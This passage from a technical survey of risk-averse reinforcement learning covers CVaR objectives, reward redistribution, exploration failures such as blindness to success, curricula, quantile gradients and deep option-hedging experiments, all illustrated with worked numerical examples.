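This objective can make an agent reject a better outcome that carries no risk. Suppose one route always pays 5 and then 5, and another always pays −10 and then 22. Both totals are certain, so at every risk level the first route has a CVaR of 10 and the second has a CVaR of 12. But the variance of the second route's per-step rewards is 256, and any λ above about 0.004 makes the agent choose the first route. The penalty also counts large gains against a policy, because it treats rewards above and below the average alike.

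Bisi and colleagues intend this sensitivity to short-term swings. They have in mind a trading desk whose managers check profits every day, so a large loss on Tuesday matters even if the desk recovers it by Friday. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that they also argue their objective usually leads to smoother trajectories.

They prove that the variance of the return is at most the per-step variance divided by (1 − γ)², so reducing the per-step variance also lowers this bound. The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and independent rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the return is about 7, while the bound is 100. The bound has to be this loose because the per-step variance doesn't measure whether losses occur together, which is the only difference between rocky ground and clay.

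#### Local shortfall penalties

A designer can also apply the CVaR formula to single rewards. Rojas and Lee (2024), in *Burning RED*, do this for tasks that never end, where the aim is the highest average reward per step. Their agent maximises the average of

b − max(0, b − r)/α

where b is a threshold for one reward instead of a whole return. The agent adjusts b from its TD errors as it learns, so it needs neither a budget nor an outer search.

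The simplification works because the objective is the long-run CVaR of the per-step reward. With b = −2, a hundred steps with a reward of −1 produce no shortfall, while a single step with a reward of −10 produces a shortfall of 8, even if a later gain makes up for it. This objective would be sensible for a machine that is damaged as soon as it overheats. For a traveller with limited fuel, it is too cautious about the single large loss and ignores the hundred small ones.

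### Why splitting the risk level fails

Static CVaR has a nested form if the risk level can change during an episode, as *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) describes. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the agent reaches the state with the gamble in exactly the worst 10% of episodes. All the outcomes in that state belong to the tail, so the correct level there is 1 instead of 0.1. At level 1, the agent compares averages and takes the gamble, as the best static plan requires. The right sequence of levels is usually much harder to find. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) calls deriving it non-trivial and trains its static agent on the whole loss instead.

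In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level to the state and finding the levels by dynamic programming. This seemed to have important advantages over a budget because the level always lies between 0 and 1, each reward enters the Bellman equation directly, and one solution was supposed to give the best policy for every starting level. Many later papers adopted the method.

Hau, Delage and colleagues showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that the decomposition can give the wrong answer no matter how finely one discretizes the risk levels. In their counterexample, α = 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise. In the second state, it always gets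 10.

If the agent gambles, the worst half of its returns consists of −50 (probability 0.2) and 10 (probability 0.3), for a CVaR of −14. If it plays safe, the worst half consists of zeros, so the CVaR is 0 and playing safe is best.

The decomposition calculates CVaR differently. It imagines an opponent who decides what share of the tail comes from each state and chooses the split that is worst for the agent:

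| Share of the tail from the first state | Value if the agent gambles | Value if it plays safe | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

For a fixed policy, this gives the correct CVaR. The lowest value is −14 for gambling and 0 for playing safe. But the dynamic program lets the agent choose its action after the opponent has chosen the split, so it takes the better action in each row and then the lowest of those results, which is 4. No policy achieves a CVaR of 4, because a real agent has to settle on a policy before its worst episodes can be identified.

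Godbout and Durand trace the error to contradictory risk levels. In this example, the split at 0.6 gives the first state a risk level of 0.6. If the agent takes the safe action there, the worst half of its episodes all pass through the first state, so the level should have been 1. But at level 1 the method's policy gambles, because the gamble averages 40. No assignment of levels fits both the policy's actions and its actual tail. They prove that the calculated value is too high whenever such a contradiction arises.

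They also show that a single policy cannot always be optimal for every starting level. In a version with a third action, the best plans for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a current level of 0.5, but each requires a different action there.

A budget avoids this conflict because the original risk level is only used to choose the starting budget. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect methods that track accumulated rewards.

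### Learning how to divide the return

Redistribution cannot help if the environment gives a reward only at the end of an episode. Return decomposition is meant to address this by learning per-step rewards from completed episodes. The best-known method is RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues introduced in 2019. They train a recurrent neural network to predict the final return at each step from the states and actions so far. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction.

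The same idea works for a CVaR penalty. Suppose the robot picks its route by tossing a coin, its starting budget is 5, and the predictions of the final penalty are perfect. This is what happens on a trip through the crater:

| Move | Prediction after the move | Learned reward | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first move | −0.4 | | |
| S to A | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| A to C | −8 | −7.2 | 0 |
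| C to B | −8 | 0 | −7 |
| B to G | −8 | 0 | −1 |

If the robot takes the long route, its first move gets a reward of +0.4 and its later moves get 0. The first-move rewards, −0.4 and +0.4, are exactly the advantages of the two routes. The robot therefore gets useful feedback at its only decision, where the redistributed reward gives none.

The predictor needs training first. When the robot tosses a coin, only one trip in twenty goes through the crater, and a network trained on no such trips has no data from which to learn the penalty. The rarer the bad outcomes, the more episodes the network needs before its rewards are better than guesses.

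Later methods divide the return in simpler or more structured ways. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) rewards each state-action pair with the average return of the episodes that contain it. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) fits per-step rewards whose sum should match the return, using random subsets of steps to keep computation manageable for long episodes. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write code that breaks performance into several factors before the fitting begins.

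These methods aim to preserve the expected return, which is not enough for CVaR. If the new rewards add up to the original return in every episode, the return distribution and its CVaR at every risk level stay the same, but if the totals match only on average, the tail can disappear. Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 20 at the end of one trip in ten because a parcel broke at random. The recorded states and actions don't show which trips these are, so the best prediction is a penalty of 2 on every trip. A learner that replaced the real penalty with this prediction would calculate a CVaR of −2 at α = 0.1, when the true value is −20.

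RUDDER's theory allows a designer to divide up either an episode's actual return or its expected value given the states and actions. Only dividing the actual return is safe for a risk-averse objective, because it preserves each episode's total. Any gap between the predicted and actual return must then be added as a final correction, so the robot would get −2 along the way and either +2 or −18 at the end. In a bad episode, most of the penalty would still arrive as late as before.

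Once the designer has fixed a threshold and turned the objective into an expected shortfall, the per-step rewards only need to add up to the true penalty on average. Kim and Min's weighted rewards therefore work even though their totals differ from the true penalty on individual trips. But the averages must match for every policy the agent might consider, and they may not if the decomposition ignores the budget.

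Suppose a route has two optional hazards that cost 6 each, and the robot starts with a budget of 8. One hazard causes no shortfall, and both together cause a shortfall of 4. If the recorded trips cover the four combinations equally often, the best fit that gives each hazard its own fixed reward is this:

| Hazards crossed | True penalty | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 0 | −1 |
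| Both | −4 | −3 |

Both columns average −1 over the recorded trips, but the fitted rewards are −2 for each hazard. The correct rewards are 0 for the first hazard, which the robot's cushion would have covered, and −4 for the second. When the robot's state includes its budget, the robot can distinguish the two situations, and the redistributed reward gives the correct values without any fitting.

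## Exploration when only the worst outcomes count

Crediting a loss to the right step helps only after the agent has experienced the loss. Risk aversion also causes an exploration problem that ordinary sparse rewards do not. Differences between good episodes don't affect the agent's objective, so it can find an excellent route and learn nothing from it.

### How few episodes count

The best threshold is the α-quantile of the return, so if returns are continuous, a fraction 1 − α of episodes end with no shortfall. At α = 0.05, about 50 of 1,000 episodes end with a penalty and the other 950 with zero. If many returns equal the threshold, fewer episodes end with a penalty, and on the long route from S to G none do.

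Redistribution does not change this number. For a given starting budget, it only shifts every episode's total by the same constant, so all episodes that end above the threshold still have equal totals. If the environment's rewards are never positive, each redistributed reward in these episodes is zero.

A reward of zero can still be informative. If a Q-learning agent values an action at −2 and the next trip ends without a shortfall, the update raises the estimate.

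### A cost that no algorithm can avoid

Suppose every episode returns 0 (failure) or 1 (success), and α = 0.05. If one option fails 5% of the time, its worst 5% of episodes are all failures and its CVaR is 0. If another fails 4% of the time, a fifth of its worst 5% are successes and its CVaR is 0.2. This difference in CVaR comes from one extra failure per hundred episodes. An agent needs about 3,400 trials of each option to reduce the standard error of the difference in failure rates to half a percentage point, which is half the gap. At α = 0.1, failure rates of 10% and 8% produce the same difference in CVaR, and the agent needs about 1,600 trials of each option to reduce the standard error to half the gap.

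*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* turns a comparison of this kind into a lower bound. Regret here is the total CVaR that the agent loses while learning, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For every algorithm and every α below ½, there is a problem on which the expected regret is at least a constant times

√(SAK/α)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of episodes. The risk-neutral bound is √(SAK), so at α = 0.05 the regret is larger by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Average regret per episode falls with the square root of K, so the agent needs about 20 times as many episodes to reach the same average.

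Changing when the agent receives the penalty cannot improve on this bound, because it holds for any algorithm that observes the environment's rewards, including one that redistributes them across steps. The proof starts from problems with a single decision, where reward follows action immediately, and extends them to longer episodes that give a reward only at the last step. But this is a worst-case bound, and tasks with informative rewards along the way may be easier.

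The paper's own algorithm comes close to the bound by being optimistic about risk. It subtracts a bonus from the estimated shortfall, so that rarely tried actions look safer than the data suggest. The simpler version of the bonus is

√(L/n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state and L is a logarithmic term. The bonus does not depend on the budget, because the agent already knows how rewards change it.

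The size of the bonus matters because the threshold formula divides every error by α. Suppose L = 16 and the agent has tried an action 10,000 times. The bonus is then 0.04, which at α = 0.05 becomes an uncertainty of 0.8 in a CVaR that can only lie between 0 and 1. A second version uses the variance of the shortfall, which is small because most episodes have none. In the single-decision problem, it gives

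√(2αL/n) + L/n

or about 0.014 for the same numbers, and an uncertainty of 0.28. For longer episodes, the proof that this bonus matches the lower bound needs the condition on the density of returns mentioned earlier. Without that condition, the proven regret grows with 1/α instead of 1/√α, a factor of 20 instead of 4.5 at α = 0.05. The paper leaves open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

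Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, extend the approach to environments with too many states to count. Their algorithm learns a compact description of the environment with d dimensions and bases its bonus on that. To get within ε of the best CVaR, it needs a number of episodes that grows as

H⁷A²d⁴/(α²ε²)

where H is the length of an episode. The factor 1/α² is 400 at α = 0.05, far more than the 20 implied by the lower bound.

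### Blindness to success

Most CVaR experiments with neural networks use policy gradients without such bonuses, and these methods have another, avoidable problem. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call it blindness to success and illustrate it with a maze. The agent gets 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes. The guard takes an exponentially distributed number of points that averages 32, so the loss is sometimes much larger. A longer path avoids the guard.

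Suppose the short path takes 8 steps and the long one takes 24. An agent on the short path loses an average of 6.4 points per trip, but an average of about 76 in the worst 5% of trips.

| Behaviour | Average return | CVaR at 0.05 | Average shortfall, η = −32 | Average shortfall, η = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 1.6 | −68 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Never reaching the target or the guard | −32 | −32 | 0 | 24 |
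| Long path | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

By CVaR, wandering until the episode ends is better than taking the short path. The long path is far better than both, but an agent using a threshold of −32 has no reason to prefer it to wandering, because neither has a shortfall.

The standard CVaR policy gradient can stay at that threshold indefinitely. It runs a batch of N episodes, estimates the α-quantile from their returns, and discards every episode above it. It then weights the actions in each remaining episode by

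return − estimated quantile

If the worst episodes all return −32, the estimated quantile is −32 and every weight is zero, so the policy stops changing.

The experiment used 400 episodes per update and α = 0.05, so the optimiser used only the worst 20 episodes in each update. In most updates, those 20 episodes reached neither the guard nor the target, and each had a return of −32. The agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 20, so the optimiser never used them.

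Greenberg and colleagues prove that escape by luck is very unlikely. Suppose a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, and β is larger than α. The probability that the gradient becomes nonzero at any point in the next n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the bound is about 1 in 80 million even over a million updates. Larger batches lower it because they make the quantile estimate more accurate.

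The tail can be exactly flat only when returns are discrete. With continuous returns, the gradient does not vanish, but each episode's weight is still zero or negative. The update therefore makes the actions in bad episodes less likely but never specifically reinforces the actions in a good one.

Redistributing the penalty would not break the tie between wandering and the long path in the maze. With η = −32, the agent starts with a budget of 32, which covers all the points it can lose by walking, so every redistributed reward is zero for both. The algorithm can get stuck because it estimates the threshold from the current policy. The best threshold for an agent that wanders is −32, and wandering is one of the best policies for that threshold. An algorithm that improves the two in turn can therefore stop there, even though changing both together would raise the CVaR from −32 to −8.

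### Trying other thresholds

An agent whose state includes a budget can break the tie by starting some episodes at a different threshold. In the maze, an agent that starts with η = −8 falls short by 24 if it wanders and by 0 if it takes the long path.

Kim and Min draw the starting threshold of each episode from a normal distribution centred on the current best estimate. In their gridworld, the standard deviation is 45 for the first 2,000 episodes, then falls to 30 and 15, and reaches zero after 6,000 of the 15,000 episodes. They liken this to ε-greedy exploration, except that it randomly varies the agent's caution instead of its actions. As with ε-greedy, a designer has to choose the schedule by trial and error.

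Muni and colleagues draw the starting budget uniformly from their whole grid. Some episodes therefore start so far below the threshold that the agent behaves as if it were risk-neutral, which gives the learner this experience without training a separate risk-neutral policy.

Ávila Pires and colleagues show that one neural network can learn many such behaviours. They trained an agent on the Atari game Pong with the budget as an input, and it could then reach different specified scores depending on its starting budget.

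Random starting budgets change how the agent behaves. Muni and colleagues also relabel recorded moves with other budgets, which lets the agent learn from its successes. A clean trip on the short route from S to G has a return of −3, which produces no penalty from a starting budget of 5 but a penalty of 3 from a starting budget of 0. The trip therefore provides nonzero rewards for some entries in the table, even though it succeeded at the agent's actual budget.

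Relabelling cannot show what happens after actions the agent has not tried, so the algorithm's convergence theorem still requires the agent to try every action in every environment state infinitely often. The per-step reward does nothing to ensure this.

In an ablation, Kim and Min trained their gridworld agent with and without random starting thresholds, and with and without values pretrained on a risk-neutral policy. All four versions used the per-step signal based on predicted tail probabilities.

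| | Values start at zero | Pretrained values |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting threshold | Too little exploration, poor performance | Found a safer route |
| Random starting thresholds | Settled on a suboptimal route | Found a safer route faster and more consistently |

Without pretraining, the per-step signal was not enough, even with random thresholds. Kim and Min attribute this to blindness to success. The evidence is a set of heat maps of the cells that agents visited after 2,000 and 12,000 training iterations, with no scores, so it does not show how much each technique contributed.

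The settings probably made the task harder. If the ablation used the same schedule as the main runs, the chance of a random action fell from 100% to zero over the first 2,000 episodes. After that, an agent with a fixed threshold could discover new routes only through slips or changes in its value estimates. The gridworld also has a tie like the one in the maze. With a threshold of −50, neither a robot that dodges obstacles for 40 steps nor one that reaches the goal has a shortfall.

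### Becoming risk-averse gradually

Pretraining gives the agent successful episodes before it becomes cautious. Greenberg and colleagues get a similar effect with a risk curriculum, which starts training at a risk level of 1 and lowers it gradually. At update m of M, the level is

max(α, 1 − (1 − α) × m / (0.8M))

In the maze, with 250 updates and α = 0.05, the risk level is 0.525 after 100 updates and reaches 0.05 after 200. At a level of 1, the optimiser uses every episode, including the successful ones, even when the worst episodes all have the same return.

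A weakness of the curriculum is that an agent that starts out risk-neutral learns the short path. Greenberg and colleagues therefore also oversample bad conditions. A separate sampler controls how often the guard appears and how much it charges, settings the agent does not observe. The sampler uses the cross-entropy method to make the conditions that produced the worst returns more common. A fifth of the episodes still use the original conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the agent learns.

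Only the combination worked in the maze:

| Training method | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | Did not learn the long path |
| Oversampling only | Did not learn the long path |
| Curriculum only | Short path |
| Curriculum and oversampling | Long path |

Greenberg and colleagues explain that the curriculum lets the optimiser use good strategies, while the oversampling tests those strategies under bad conditions. But the algorithm also gives less weight to episodes from the conditions it oversamples, which in theory leaves the average update unchanged. Oversampling must therefore have changed the outcome by making updates less noisy, or by letting heavily oversampled bad conditions count for more than they should, because the algorithm never lets a weight fall below 1/5.

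If the sampler could draw episodes only from the worst fraction α, the variance of the gradient would fall by at least a factor of 1/α, or 20 at α = 0.05. A real sampler reduces it less because it can only change the conditions it controls.

The combined method also did well in two other simulations. In one, a driving game with α = 0.01, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. The leading car makes 20 random choices and brakes hard with a probability of 0.2% each time, so only about 4% of episodes contain an emergency stop. The method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method stayed too far behind the car, and its CVaR was worse than a risk-neutral agent's.

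In the other simulation, agents allocated servers to a website with rare surges in demand. The risk-neutral agent ran four servers by default and coped poorly with surges. The standard CVaR agent ran eight at all times. The combined method ran five and added more when a surge came, which gave it both a better CVaR and a better average than the standard CVaR agent.

Oversampling requires control over the training conditions. A designer usually has this control in a simulator, and sometimes outside one, for example by collecting driving data at busier times of day.

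Greenberg and colleagues also report that starting the standard CVaR method from a risk-neutral policy only led it to the short path. In Kim and Min's ablation, by contrast, pretraining was essential. The results may differ because of how the agents learn after pretraining. Kim and Min's agent stores values for many thresholds and keeps updating all of them. The policy-gradient agent has a single policy, and once it reliably takes the short path, its batches may contain few episodes on the long one.

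### Fixing the threshold in advance

Return capping (Mead and colleagues, 2025) removes the dependence on the current policy. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes it as maximising the expected value of min(return, η), where η is the α-quantile of the return under the best CVaR policy. Returns above this cap all count the same, so the agent gains nothing by taking risks to exceed it. Every episode still contributes to the update, including the successful ones.

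The method divides the capped return into per-step rewards. If kₜ is the discounted total collected up to and including step t, the reward is

min(kₜ, η) − min(kₜ₋₁, η)

Muni and colleagues list return capping among the heuristics that designers use to cope with sparse rewards, but its per-step formula is their redistributed reward in different notation, apart from where the discount factor appears. The budget, discounted back to the start, is the running total minus η, so subtracting η from both terms gives the change in the shortfall. Muni and colleagues search over η, while return capping requires it in advance.

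η also determines how often the agent gets a nonzero reward. Luo and Delage use a maze with a reward of −1 per step, a reward of 10 at the goal and a limit of 100 steps. One square on the shortest path adds random noise with a standard deviation of 30. The safe path takes 11 steps and returns about 0, so the right η is about 0, and the agent can lose almost nothing before its return falls below η. It therefore loses a point immediately with every step and regains the points when it reaches the goal. If η came from an agent that wanders for all 100 steps, it would be −100, and every redistributed reward for wandering would be zero.

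Much of this benefit would remain if the agent received the penalty only at the end. With η = 0, a trip that never reaches the goal would end with a penalty of about 100 and a safe trip with almost none, which is enough to tell them apart.

### Borrowing a risk-neutral policy

In many tasks, a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one should do the same thing most of the time. A careful driver on an empty motorway just follows the road. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, build this into the policy:

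probability of an action = w × (adjustable policy) + (1 − w) × (risk-neutral policy)

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. The CVaR gradient trains the adjustable policy and the weight. A separate algorithm trains the risk-neutral policy on all recorded episodes, so the good ones are not wasted.

On an earlier version of the same maze, with α = 0.1 and 50 episodes per update, the standard CVaR gradient was zero most of the time, and the agent never learned a reasonable policy. The short path has a CVaR of roughly −50, much better than the −100 from wandering, so even learning that path would have been an improvement, and caution itself does not explain the failure. The mixture started with the optimal risk-neutral policy and learned the safe path. It gave the adjustable policy a high weight only near the start, where the safe and short paths diverge.

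The mixture also helped with simulated robots at α = 0.2. A two-legged and a four-legged robot earned rewards for moving away from their starting point in either direction, but one direction had a region with noisy rewards. The standard CVaR agents stayed close to the start, so they avoided the noise but missed most of the reward. The mixture agents moved away in the direction without noisy rewards. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum on a cart, the standard method learned a good cautious policy without the mixture.

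A risk-neutral policy trained beforehand was less useful in a lunar landing game, where landing on the right added noise to the reward. Luo and colleagues trained the risk-neutral part for 3,000 episodes, froze it and then trained the rest, but the result was suboptimal. They suggest that the frozen policy was trained mostly on states near its own best routes and so gave poor guidance elsewhere.

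### Learning from quantiles

Luo and Delage keep the CVaR gradient and add a second one that uses every episode. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles from level 0 to α, so the agent can also raise it by raising those quantiles. Their objective is

ω × CVaR + (1 − ω) × (average of the quantiles below α)

with ω between 0 and 1. The two terms are the same quantity, so the best policy does not change. But a quantile has a Bellman equation of its own, which allows the agent to learn it step by step from all its data.

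A neural network estimates the quantiles of the remaining return in each state. In the simplest version, the score for an action at level α is

α − (fraction of predicted outcomes below the current quantile)

At α = 0.1, an action scores 0.1 if every predicted outcome after it is above the quantile and −0.9 if every one is below. Common good outcomes therefore raise the score slightly, while rare bad ones lower it much more. This means successful episodes can make their actions more likely, which the standard CVaR weights never do directly. After each reward, the algorithm recalculates the agent's quantile level, similar to tracking how much of a budget remains.

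Luo and Delage compared this method with several others on the maze, the lunar lander and the pendulum, using ten random seeds for each experiment. Each method updated its policy every 20 episodes, so at α = 0.1 the standard CVaR gradient used only about two episodes per update.

| Method | Maze (α = 0.1) | Lunar lander (α = 0.2) | Pendulum (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | No reasonable policy | Learned more slowly than capping or quantiles | Slow, but avoided the noisy region |
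| Predicted tail probabilities | Some early reward, then failure | No reasonable policy | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Return capping | High return, but the safe path only in some runs | High return, but did not reliably land on the quiet side | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Mixture policy | Not tested | Slightly better than the standard gradient | Faster than the standard gradient, slower than the rest |
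| Quantile gradient added | Safe path in all runs, learned quickly | High return, almost always landed on the quiet side | High return and avoided the noise |

The quantile method did best overall, although Luo and Delage have not proved that it converges from an arbitrary starting point. Its policy depends only on the environment's state, and such policies cannot always achieve the best CVaR. Luo and Delage chose tasks where the cautious behaviour is easy to recognise, and a policy without memory can achieve it in these tasks.

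Return capping is the closest of these methods to redistribution. It found the goal in the maze where the standard gradient failed, but it often failed to learn the cautious behaviour. In the maze, it also had the correct threshold from the start, while the standard method had to estimate one from its own poor episodes, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from per-step rewards and how much from a better threshold.

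## Option hedging: the same problem with late and with per-step rewards

Researchers in finance have trained agents on the same risk-averse task, hedging an option, with late rewards and with per-step rewards. Their results show which learning methods have trouble with a late reward.

### The hedging task

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on a fixed date. If the strike is 100, the bank that sold the option owes 20 if the share ends at 120 and nothing if it ends at 100 or below. The bank collects a premium when it sells the option, then holds some of the shares so that it gains on them when the payout grows. At each trading date it decides how many to hold.

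Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, write the bank's final profit or loss as

premium − payout + gains on the shares − trading costs

They train a neural network to choose the holdings that minimise the risk of this total. Their method works with any convex risk measure, including CVaR.

The usual benchmark is the delta hedge from the Black–Scholes model, the standard formula for pricing options. An option's delta is the amount by which its price changes when the share price rises by 1. Holding that many shares removes all risk if the bank can trade continuously at no cost and the share's volatility is constant. None of these three conditions holds in real markets, so a learned hedge may do better.

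Like the robot in the crater problem, a bank that minimises CVaR needs to remember its profit or loss so far. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) therefore adds this amount to the state, following Bäuerle and Ott.

### Booking one loss at different dates

Suppose a share costs 100 and then rises or falls by 10 on each of two later dates, with equal probability. There is no interest and trading is free. A bank sells a call with a strike of 100 for 5, its fair price. The perfect hedge is to hold half a share at first, then one share if the price rises to 110 or none if it falls to 90. With this hedge, the bank breaks even whatever happens.

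Now suppose the bank buys only 0.2 of a share at date 0. The price rises to 110, the bank corrects its holding to one share, and the price rises again to 120. The bank loses 3, entirely because of its first decision. Here are three ways to turn that loss into rewards:

| Date | Share price | Cash paid and received | Share gains, with the payout at the end | Share gains, with the option revalued |
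|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −15 | +5 | 0 |
| 1 | 110 | −88 | +2 | −3 |
| 2 | 120 | +100 | −10 | 0 |
| Total | | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Cherrat and colleagues use the cash payments as rewards. Hientzsch (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Stochastic Optimal Control for Final Quadratic Hedging*, uses the share gains and charges the payout on the last date. Both are forms of cash-flow accounting. In profit-and-loss accounting (the last column), the bank also records each change in the value of the option it owes, which rises from 5 to 10 and then to 20. Because these changes telescope, both accounting methods give the same total on each price path, and therefore the same value for any measure of the risk of the final result.

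Only revaluation records the loss at date 1. No scheme could record it earlier, because the profit or loss from a position is known only at the next date, as *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Cash-flow accounting also gives rewards along the way, but they can mislead. For example, the reward of 2 at date 1 looks like a success, although the bank held too few shares.

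The accounting also limits what redistribution can do for a CVaR agent, because redistribution can pass on a loss only once the environment's own rewards include it. If the threshold is 0 and the payout comes at the end, the budget goes to 5, 7 and −3. The redistributed rewards are then 0, 0 and −3, so the whole penalty still arrives on the last date. With revaluation, the budget goes to 0, −3 and −3, and the penalty arrives at date 1.

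Revaluation is another case of potential-based shaping, with minus the option's value as the potential. It reacts sooner than min(0, z) because an option's price includes an estimate of what the bank will have to pay later.

### The need for a pricing model

To revalue an option at every date, the bank needs its market price or a model to calculate one. Ding, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hedging with Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* that every way of getting these values has problems. There is too little real data on option prices to train an agent. A program that generates option prices alongside share prices has to satisfy strict conditions. If the designer assumes a formula for how the share price moves, the agent does poorly on real prices. The paper therefore gives the agent a single reward on the last date, equal to minus the square of the final profit or loss.

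Valuation errors in the rewards don't change the best hedge if the agent's objective depends only on the total. Suppose a faulty model values the option at 13 instead of 10 when the share reaches 110. The rewards in the last column become 0, −6 and +3, which still total −3. The error attributes gains and losses to the wrong dates, which may slow learning. A faulty model does change the best hedge if the designer also uses it to simulate the training prices.

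Cao, Chen, Hull and Poulos compared the two kinds of accounting in 2021, for a bank that minimised its average hedging cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. They found that revaluation worked well with a fairly simple pricing model, even one that did not match the process behind the simulated share prices. The later experiments described here do not repeat this comparison; they mostly keep the reward fixed and vary the learning algorithm.

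### Eight algorithms with one final reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Option Hedging*, Neagu, Godin and Kosseim (2025) trained eight algorithms to hedge a one-year call with twelve monthly decisions. They simulated prices from a model fitted to 2000–2024 data for the S&P 500, a US share index. The state contained the date, the share price and the value of the bank's portfolio. The only reward came at the end and was minus the squared loss, or zero if the bank made a profit.

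The table gives the square root of the average squared loss on new price paths, with profits counted as zero. The Monte Carlo policy gradient is the deep hedging method of Buehler and colleagues. DDPG and TD3 are actor–critic methods that learn action values with one-step TD.

| Method | Risk of the final loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo policy gradient | 0.81 | 24 minutes |
| Black–Scholes delta hedge | 0.90 | None |
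| PPO | 0.94 | 6 hours |
| TD3 | 1.01 | 10 hours 20 minutes |
| Deep Q-learning | 1.03 | 6 hours 32 minutes |
| DDPG | 1.05 | 9 hours 37 minutes |
| Three variants of deep Q-learning | 1.07 to 1.18 | 6 to 8 hours |

Only the Monte Carlo policy gradient beat the delta hedge. It was also easy to tune. On the validation data, 80 of its 81 combinations of settings beat the benchmark, compared with three for PPO, and PPO's training was unstable with all three.

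Neagu and colleagues attribute the ranking to the sparse reward. The two best learning methods update only at the end of an episode, while the others bootstrap from value estimates that are badly wrong at first.

This is probably only part of the explanation. PPO also learns from complete episodes, yet its result was closer to TD3's than to the Monte Carlo policy gradient's. Twelve steps is a short delay for algorithms that made 500,000 updates, which was ample to propagate the final reward back to the first decision. The methods also differed in other ways. For example, deep Q-learning could choose among only 51 holdings, and the Monte Carlo method had 9 settings to tune, while the others had 17 to 27. A direct test would train the same algorithms with per-step rewards, which Neagu and colleagues suggest as further work.

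Hientzsch's experiments point the same way. The task was to hedge a 30-day call and minimise the square of the final error. One agent used deep hedging. The other was an actor–critic agent with two critics, one for the expected total Q and one for the expected square of the total, K. Since (r + G)² = r² + 2rG + G², the target for K is

r² + 2rQ + K

where Q and K on the right are the estimates for the next step. Any error in Q therefore carries over into K.

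After 50,000 episodes each, the two agents had similar average results, but the actor–critic agent's results varied much more than the deep hedging agent's, with larger losses and larger profits. The same happened with 10-, 60- and 90-day options. When Hientzsch trained the agents on prices with constant volatility and tested them with changing volatility, the difference in spread became very large. With trading costs, both agents beat the delta hedge on average, and the deep hedging agent did so more consistently.

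For both agents the payout came on the last date, so its lateness cannot fully explain the difference between them. Their networks and training settings also differed. Hientzsch reports the results as histograms, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was. Hientzsch mentions that revaluation might suit some algorithms better but did not use it, because the agents could learn without it.

### Imitating a known hedge first

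Ding and colleagues keep the late reward but train the critic on λ-returns, the weighted averages of n-step returns described earlier, because one-step TD passes a late reward back slowly. They also add a recurrent network that retains information about recent prices.

Before any of this, the agent learns to imitate an expert, a practice known as behaviour cloning. The expert is the delta hedge, calculated with the volatility implied by the option's market price. The agent then practises on simulated index prices. Ding and colleagues tested it on real options on the S&P 500 and on the CSI 300, a Chinese share index, from the first half of 2024. The options had at most a month to run. These are the average squared errors without trading costs, in thousands of squared index points:

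| Method | S&P 500 | CSI 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.175 | 0.529 |
| Full method without the recurrent network | 0.389 | 0.610 |
| Full method without imitation | 0.903 | 0.675 |
| Delta hedge (the expert) | 0.184 | 0.602 |
| PPO | 1.005 | 0.847 |
| A2C, a simpler actor–critic method | 2.620 | 0.805 |
| SAC, an actor–critic method with one-step TD | 3.249 | 6.182 |
| DDPG | 7.295 | 12.587 |
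| TD3 | 8.144 | 17.694 |

The three methods that rely on one-step TD did worst in both markets, as expected if late rewards harm such methods most. But most of the full method's advantage on the S&P 500 came from imitation. Without it, the λ-returns and the recurrent network together lowered the error only from PPO's 1.005 to 0.903. With imitation, the final agent was 5% better than its expert on the S&P 500 and 12% better on the CSI 300. Trading costs of 0.04% made imitation even more important on the CSI 300, where the error without it rose from 0.668 to 4.061.

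So the agent mostly avoided the credit-assignment problem by starting from a policy that was already good. The final reward can be computed without a pricing model, but the agent still depended on one because the expert's holdings come from the Black–Scholes formula.

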